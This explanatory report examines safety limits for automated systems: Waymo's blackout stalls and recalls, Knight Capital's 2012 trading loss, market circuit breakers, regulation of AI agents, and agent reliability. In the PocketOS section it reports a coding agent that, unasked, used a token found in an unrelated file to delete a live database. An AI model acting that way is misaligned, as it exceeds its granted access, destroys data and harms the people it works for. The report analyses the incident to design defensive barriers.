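| 20 | 2 | about 13 | 30 seconds |

In this example, cutting the number of questions from ten an hour to two helps more than tripling the staff. It is also more realistic, since few companies would pay 47 extra people who are needed only during blackouts.

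The order in which remote staff answer the cars' requests also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Smith suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone. He also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection or had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account points to overload instead, but a larger disaster could easily take down the mobile network, and adding staff would not help then.

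### A safe state for one car and for a city

A car that stops when it is unsure is fail-safe in the ordinary sense, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. SAE J3016, the industry's standard on driving automation, calls the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that this condition needs a minimum standard. Under J3016, a level 4 system has to reach it without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

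A stopped car does more harm when many others have stopped too. As Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." Suppose each of 800 ordinary drivers has a 1% chance of being stuck at any given moment, independently of the others. On average eight are stuck, and almost never more than 20. Traffic can flow around eight cars spread over a city. In the queue example, one blackout stops 560 cars, many of them at the same busy junctions.

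A safe state for a fleet therefore has to leave the streets usable. The cars have to stop outside traffic lanes and junctions, and someone has to be able to move any car that doesn't. Emergency access is the hardest part because even a few minutes' delay matters. At the 17:32 fire, the city sent driverless-car companies two messages within five minutes telling their cars to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked the street completely, and 21 minutes after the first message a dispatcher was on hold with the company. Such messages can keep other cars away, but they may not move a car that has already stopped and is waiting for an answer.

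Suspending the service was the right kind of response, much as exchanges sometimes halt a whole market, but it came 55 minutes after the surge in requests. The city's reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension, since cancelling rides does not move cars that are already stuck. The blackout also affected the depots the cars were supposed to return to, so if a plan relies on depots, they need to work without mains power.

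Waymo's cars were not the main cause of the disruption. The city had told people to stay at home, junctions without working traffic lights were jammed anyway, and most of the emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city accepts that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the blackout. It is more concerned about a much larger fleet or a major earthquake, when evacuees and crews responding to fires and gas leaks would need clear roads.

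The problem was also foreseeable. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting effective help, and the company dealt with the issue only after the mayor sent a text message. City officials had recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping in traffic before Waymo received commercial approval in August 2023.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can act sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. In March, a Waymo manager told the supervisors that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*; see the last row of the table above). The company gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort operational problems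 by urgency.

The change removes a check as well as a delay. If remote staff almost always answered "go", the check prevented few mistakes and Waymo loses little by dropping it. If they stopped one car in 100 from pulling out at the wrong moment, 7,000 crossings without the check would include up to 70 bad decisions. Waymo has the records to estimate which is closer to the truth, but has not published them.

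The fix is also specific to blackouts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). On 18 November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo responded much earlier than it had in the blackout, and the smaller fleet left fewer cars to get stuck.

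San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans from every operator, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Operators would consult the emergency services on these plans, test them in joint exercises and tell cities where and for how long their cars stop. In its January filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in that proceeding. At the March hearing, it apologised and took responsibility for what it called "communication gaps".

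### Watching a fleet in service

Waymo monitors its own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, requires it to report certain crashes. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day, filed the required report five days later and said that the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation.

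If a fault is serious enough, the company has to recall the vehicles. For a robotaxi this rarely involves a garage. Waymo owns all its cars, so it can send them new software or stop them from using certain roads. It announced five recalls in twelve months:

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had finished | 3,067 | New software |
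| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | Fewer roads and times of operation |
| June 2026 | Drove into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | New software |

The flood recall followed a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, which no carmaker could do with thousands of human drivers. The restriction in effect narrowed the operating domain until Waymo could find a better solution.

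Central control spreads mistakes just as quickly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. The new release changed how they predicted the movements of other road users, which caused some cars waiting for a school bus to drive on as if they were blocking it. Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet, and finished installing a fix on 17 November. There were no collisions, but the company received 12 traffic citations.

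### Whether the fixes worked

The NTSB is investigating an incident involving a Waymo car and a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones in the city. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the company's school-bus fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

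The rate of incidents may have fallen even though most came after the fix, because much more time has passed since the fix than between the faulty release and the fix. Suppose there were 100 incidents, an invented number, over about nine weeks before the fix and 50 weeks after it. If 60 came afterwards, the rate fell from 4.4 a week to 1.2. If 85 came afterwards, it did not fall. A proper comparison would also have to allow for the growth of the fleet and for school holidays. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that NHTSA has not published the total and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Citations are a weak measure, since a car gets one only if a police officer or a camera catches it. Still, the incidents after November 2025 show that the fix did not eliminate the behaviour.

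The evidence on construction zones is clearer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six Waymo cars that drove past closure signs in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then introduced countermeasures and lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo took its cars off the freeways again, began installing new software on 16 June and returned to the freeways nine days later.

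*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in these incidents. On 10 November, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were deliberately slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

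Waymo's monitoring detected the fault each time, and its committees usually acted within a day or two. The weak point was deciding when the fault was gone. Suppose a car enters one in every 10,000 closed lanes it passes. Waymo would need about 30,000 passes without an error to show with 95% confidence that new software does better (the 3/*n* rule). Nine days of driving may not provide that many, so much of the evidence would have to come from simulation or staged tests.

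The incidents also came in clusters: five on one April day in Phoenix, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November, all at the same closure near Burlingame. One would expect this from cars running identical software. If the company detected the first entry within minutes and automatically closed that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet, the other cars might stay out.

### Comparing crash rates with human drivers

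Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites next to the November recalls. The figure can be accurate despite the recalls, because crash rates don't count incidents in which a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, or delays an ambulance by 40 minutes.

A figure like this compares crashes per mile, so it depends on which human miles are used in the comparison. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, while human averages also include country roads and freeways. Waymo also takes its cars off the road in some of the most difficult conditions, such as floods, when many people still have to drive. The comparison is fair only if it leaves out human crashes in those conditions. Drunk and exhausted drivers raise the human crash rate, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still be worse than a careful, sober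 driver.

Serious crashes are so rare that chance can strongly affect comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had one, the measured reduction would be 95%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to almost 100%. With 200 expected crashes and 10 actual ones, the range would narrow to between 91% and 98%. Deaths are even rarer than serious crashes. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, but even 100 million miles without a death would be compatible with a rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles. The average on American roads is a little over one.

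Updates complicate the comparison further, because most of the miles in a long record come from software versions no longer in use. The August 2025 release introduced a new fault into a fleet with a good record, and the earlier miles contained no sign of it.

If the 95% figure is roughly right, however, taking the cars off the road exposes passengers who switch to a human driver to about 20 times as many serious crashes per mile. This favours narrow restrictions, such as keeping the cars off freeways or away from roads that flood, over suspending the whole service. Withdrawing most of the cars early is easier to justify in a blackout, because the harm then comes from the number of cars in the street.

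## Knight Capital and the limits on automated trading

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new software to one of its eight order-routing servers. For about 45 minutes Knight bought and sold shares that no customer wanted, while its staff looked for the cause. The software contained no AI. Like Waymo in the blackout, Knight relied on people to notice the problem and stop it, although a US rule already required automatic limits.

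### How an old function came back

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, reconstructed the day's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new trading programme for small investors, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, so a "yes" sent the order to the new programme on servers with the new code but switched on Power Peg on servers with the old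 code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After the move, Power Peg no longer stopped when the parent order was filled.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. The technician missed the eighth server, and no procedure required a second person to check. Releasing code in stages is supposed to expose a fault while it can still do little harm. But the exchange's programme did not open until 1 August, so the new code probably had no real orders to process before then. Knight could instead have sent flagged orders to one server at a time, with a low limit on each. The eighth server would still have failed, but staff would have known which server they had just switched on.

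At about 8:01 a.m., flagged orders for early trading began to trigger automatic emails warning of the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to staff before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, the defective code turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%.

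### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight's staff tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too, so going back to the previous version, a sensible response to many bad updates, spread the problem.

The old software was harmless only while no order carried the flag. To return to a safe state, Knight also had to block the flagged orders or disconnect SMARS from the market. NATS's engineers had a similar problem when they restarted their flight plan processor with the same plan still at the front of the queue. Knight had no procedure for deciding when its technical staff should disconnect a faulty system.

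Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from.

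### Checks between the program and the market

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and Knight had to comply from July 2011. The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Their systems must block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that seem to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong, checking over short periods as well as order by order.

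*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer with a fast trading program therefore can't switch them off to save time.

Knight had several controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were valid, so they passed those checks. The SEC concluded that Knight needed a check at the last point before orders reached the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This comparison would be a simple form of runtime assurance, and it would work without any knowledge of Power Peg.

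The figures in the SEC's order allow a rough estimate of Knight's losses under a trading limit. Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 89,000 a minute, and each cost Knight $115 on average. Suppose a separate program disconnected SMARS as soon as it made 10,000 trades within a minute, counting each trade as one order. At the average rate, SMARS would reach that limit in about seven seconds, and Knight would lose 10,000 × $115, or about $1.2 million.

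| Control | Trades | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | 4,000,000 | $460 million |
| A person disconnects SMARS after five minutes | 444,000 | $51 million |
| SMARS slows to 10,000 trades a minute but continues for 45 minutes | 450,000 | $52 million |
| SMARS stops after 10,000 trades in a minute | 10,000 | $1.2 million |
| SMARS stops when the unwanted position reaches $2 million | 1,200 | $140,000 |

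A limit that only slows the orders reduces the loss by about as much as a person who takes five minutes to act. The losses in the table are calculated in proportion to trades, but a smaller position would have moved prices less and been easier to sell, so the lower figures may be too high.

The order-rate limit can also miss slower faults. If the eighth server alone traded at an eighth of the average rate, it made about 11,000 trades a minute, barely enough to trigger the stop. With that limit alone, a slightly slower fault could have continued all day. The $2 million position limit would have caught slow and fast faults, which is a good reason to have both limits.

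Stopping the orders also does not reverse trades already made. Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by mistake, though $2 million of shares is a much smaller problem than several billion dollars' worth.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The commission also criticised Knight's response to an earlier error in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

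Many brokers still apply the rule badly. *Market Access Rule*, part of the 2026 guidance from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists common failings. Some firms set limits too high to be useful, or raise them during the day without making sure they return to normal. Others leave out certain types of order, or rely on an outside vendor's controls without understanding them. Some have several separate controls but never look at the combined total. FINRA recommends that firms regularly test whether their blocks stop orders.

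### Halting the whole market

A broker's limits can contain one firm's mistake, but they do not help when hundreds of firms sell at once and each stays within its limits. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. The fall did not trigger the market-wide trading halt, which then required a drop of 10%.

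Exchanges responded by limiting each stock to a price band around its recent average, 5% either way for most large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses for several minutes.

They also tightened the market-wide halts, which depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

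The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. A working group of the exchanges, FINRA and several large trading firms examined those four days in its *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
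| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and all the stocks in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest step was the manual notification of the exchange that trades futures on the index, which had to learn of each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading about a minute late.

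### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

The main objection to market-wide halts is that traders know where the limit is and can act before the market reaches it, which can push the market towards the limit. The pressure in a boiler, by contrast, does not rise because the shutdown valve is about to close. The objection does not apply to a broker's internal limit, which other traders cannot see.

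Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, explains the argument in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. During a halt, investors can't sell their shares, whatever the news. Some would rather sell beforehand, and the price has to drop to attract buyers who will accept that risk. The drop brings the halt closer, so more investors want to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

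China's experience in 2016 seemed to confirm it. From the start of that year, a 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The market closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism from the next day. Its spokesman said the mechanism was not the main reason for the slump, but its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

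Analysts told Reuters that the two limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The United States had made a similar mistake in October 1997. Trading first halted after a fall of 4.5%. Prices reached the second limit, at about 7%, 24 minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then raised both limits.

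Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is under the current US limits. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market with and without a halt. In the model, prices swing more and trading increases as the market nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. They found the same pattern in trades of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. But large falls tend to be turbulent anyway, and there was no US market without a halt to compare them with. In the model, a halt can leave investors as a whole better or worse off, depending on whether it mostly prevents irrational trades or useful ones.

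The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found the opposite in the March 2020 halts. It reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and that prices steadied afterwards. Another study of the same four days, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found larger price swings immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

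The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that prices kept falling after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either limit. It drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the market has never reached. Like the trade body, the group consisted largely of organisations that run the halts or trade on the exchanges.

March 2020 is also a poor test. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so traders had hardly any time to rush to sell before the limit. The market approached the limit gradually only on 18 March.

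The evidence is clearer on where to set a limit. The S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, while China's index did so twice in its first four days under the new rule. Chen recommends wider limits for markets that normally fluctuate more. He also wants regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, and he saw no obvious ones in March 2020.

### AI agents that trade and pay

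The Market Access Rule suits AI agents because it applies to the order, regardless of whether a person, a fixed program or a language model decided to place it. An AI agent that made Knight's mistake would face the same credit and size limits.

In 2025 and 2026 regulators mostly issued advice and announced plans. FINRA warned brokers in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and be hard to audit. US bank regulators revised their guidance on financial models in April 2026 but left out AI agents, as quintona notes in *Agent Risk Management*. The chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, has said the agency may write new rules for AI used in trading and advice (*AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*).

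Britain has gone somewhat further. Its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework that will cover how agents identify themselves, what authority users can give them and who is accountable, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed, and that firms must work out which of these activities need its authorisation.

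Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026), "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." She added that a human could not realistically approve everything these agents do. At Knight's speed, a person would have had to approve about 1,500 trades a second.

Breeden's main concern about trading is that agents may react to the same event in the same way. This would be a common-cause failure across firms, and no single broker could detect it. If 200 firms each allowed their agents to sell up to $50 million of shares, the agents could sell $10 billion at once without breaking any firm's limit. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and an international research group to find out which features of agents lead to such herding. Breeden said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such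 as research, but this could change quickly.

The simulations may also help assess a market-wide stop for faulty AI. Today's halts respond only to prices and stop everyone. To stop only the AI agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, which is one practical reason the FCA is interested in identifying agents. If traders could see such a stop coming, it might also have a magnet effect.

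A bank can copy the structure of the Market Access Rule by limiting both the size of each payment and the daily total. The daily limit can stop an agent with a £200 limit per purchase from making 50 purchases of £150. But a payment within both limits may still not be what the customer wanted. For example, an agent told to book a holiday for up to £2,000 can book the wrong week for £1,900. Breeden's list of questions that regulators and the industry still have to settle includes how customers consent to a series of payments and who pays for a mistaken one.

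In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, consulted on good practice for AI. According to a response by the company Certavixx Technologies, the draft includes approval by two parties for financial transactions, a list of prohibited actions and a kill switch. A kill switch for an agent also needs a plan for unfinished work. If a bank stops an agent after it has paid for flights but before it has booked the hotel, someone has to decide whether to finish booking the trip or cancel it.

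## AI agents that deleted production data

In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In October a Swedish newspaper blamed an AI agent for the loss of a whole season of a television series, but the broadcaster's investigation found human error and no AI involvement. In both cases the amount of work lost depended largely on the state of the backups.

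### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, although nobody had told it to delete anything.

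To do this, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete live data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the volume, which contained the live database and its backups, without asking for confirmation.

The newest remaining copy of the data that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

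Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The company keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site, as Abdelwahab explains for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

The two first-hand accounts disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not, while Abdelwahab lists kinds with narrower access that PocketOS could have used. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

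In Crane's account, Cursor is the coding tool, and Anthropic supplied the model it was running, Claude Opus 4.6. Some press reports also confuse the companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), for example, states that Anthropic operates Cursor. The difference matters because Anthropic could have trained the model to ask first, Cursor could have blocked the command, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Crane had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery, which Mallett misreports as a 30-hour outage. By then PocketOS was running again on the old copy, with large gaps.

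Railway already had a suitable barrier on its website, where it kept the data from a deleted volume for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were permanent and documented as such.

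Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The rule it quoted is more informative. It forbade destructive "git" commands, which alter the stored history of a program's code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover a command to a hosting provider. A broader rule might have helped, but Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advisory, and that the systems a model connects to have to enforce the limits.

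### The Swedish series

On 14 October the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that Mastiff, which produces *The Challenge Sverige* for the channel TV4, had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished second season. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent deleted the whole project and hundreds of days of work with it (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown".

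*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a later comment by TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, that no "AI agent that acted independently" was responsible. Landymore pointed out that a person could still have made the mistake while using an AI tool. Five days after the first report, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error with no AI involved.

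That finding deserves more weight than the unnamed sources, although TV4 has an interest in the matter and the coverage contains no technical evidence for either version. A count of AI accidents based on headlines would probably still include this one.

| | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work on a test copy | Not known |
| Access | A token with full control of the hosting account | An agent on the editing server, according to the newspaper's sources; TV4 found no AI involved |
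| Missing barrier | No confirmation or delay for deletions through the API | A working backup; whether anything else was missing is not known |
| Backups | On the deleted volume, plus the host's copies at another site | Failed |
| Recovery | An old copy first, then all the data about two days later | Editors recut the season from raw footage, and the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027 |

### Measuring how reliable agents are

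Crane stresses that PocketOS was using Anthropic's top model, so buying a better one was not an option. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied whether more capable models are also more dependable. The researchers, who work at Princeton, first circulated the paper in February and later revised it to cover models released up to mid-2026. They borrowed four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields:

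- **Consistency** is whether an agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness** is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user words the request differently.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks the rules and how much harm this does.

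A success rate doesn't show most of this. Suppose two agents each try ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of the runs. One always solves the same six tasks, while the other solves each task in three of its five runs. A company can give the first agent those six tasks and keep the other four for people, but it can't rely on the second agent for any of the ten. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the scores. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.04.

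The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers excluded another 24 τ-bench tasks that contained errors. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

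Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the research tasks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

The newer models' average confidence matched their success rate better, and they broke far fewer rules. But on the research tasks they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the latest models were worse. A company needs models with this ability if it wants to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

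The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, which ranges from 0.25 to 1. An agent that deletes a database in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a trivial slip in 4% of them. The researchers keep safety out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. Their test is also too small to measure how often such disasters happen. Even if a model had no severe violations in its 130 customer-service runs, and the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about 2.3% by the 3/*n* rule.

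Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited because they used one agent program for each test and had a language model judge the safety violations. The revised paper corrects a mistake in the preprint's calculation of consistency, so scores quoted from the preprint may be wrong. It does not cover models released since mid-2026, which may have improved more.

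### Errors over long tasks

Small error rates add up when an agent works for hours. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any error ruins the result. The agent then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps successfully. A check that catches nine in ten errors before they take effect cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% and raises the chance of success to 90% (0.999^100).

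| Steps | No check | One check | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If the check is a copy of the agent's own model and so catches only half of the errors, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to 61% instead of 90%.

The calculation is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. A coding agent that writes a faulty line usually sees a test fail and tries again. The steps it can't undo matter far more. If only two of the 100 steps are irreversible and the agent eventually corrects every other error, the chance of success is 0.99², or 98%, without any check. Applying the check to those two steps raises it to 99.8%. A person could also review those two steps, but would soon stop reading if asked to approve all 100.

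Even 98% is poor at high volume. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would have about 20 irreversible errors without the check and two with it. It therefore needs to reduce the damage each error can do as well as the number of errors.

### Barriers between an agent and the data

**Least privilege** means giving a program or person only the access that the current task needs. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The agent at PocketOS needed access to staging, and a token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. A token limited to the live project might not have prevented it, because managing domains and deleting disks both concern that project. Tokens therefore need limits on what actions they allow as well as where they work. A company also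 has to control which files an agent can read, since the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had given it.

**Short-lived credentials** reduce the danger from forgotten tokens. If PocketOS had used a token that expired after an hour, the copy in the unrelated file would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. Railway now recommends a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. Short-lived tokens still need narrow permissions, because the agent took only nine seconds to delete the data.

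**Approval for irreversible actions** requires a person to approve a command before it runs. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or replying to a text message or email. An agent can also type a name, so only a message on a channel it can't access would work. The request also has to show what is at stake. Most people would stop at "Delete the live database, last changed four seconds ago?", but they would learn almost nothing from "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" Papapanagiotou (2025) recommended in a conference talk that agents have read-only access by default. To change anything, an agent would have to supply a preview and a reason, and a person would have to confirm the change.

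LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, describes policy engines that stop an agent's plan if it breaks a fixed rule, such as never deleting databases. A policy engine resembles an interlock and works only if every command has to pass through it. At PocketOS, the agent sent its command straight to Railway, so the rule would have had to apply at Railway or on the network connection to it.

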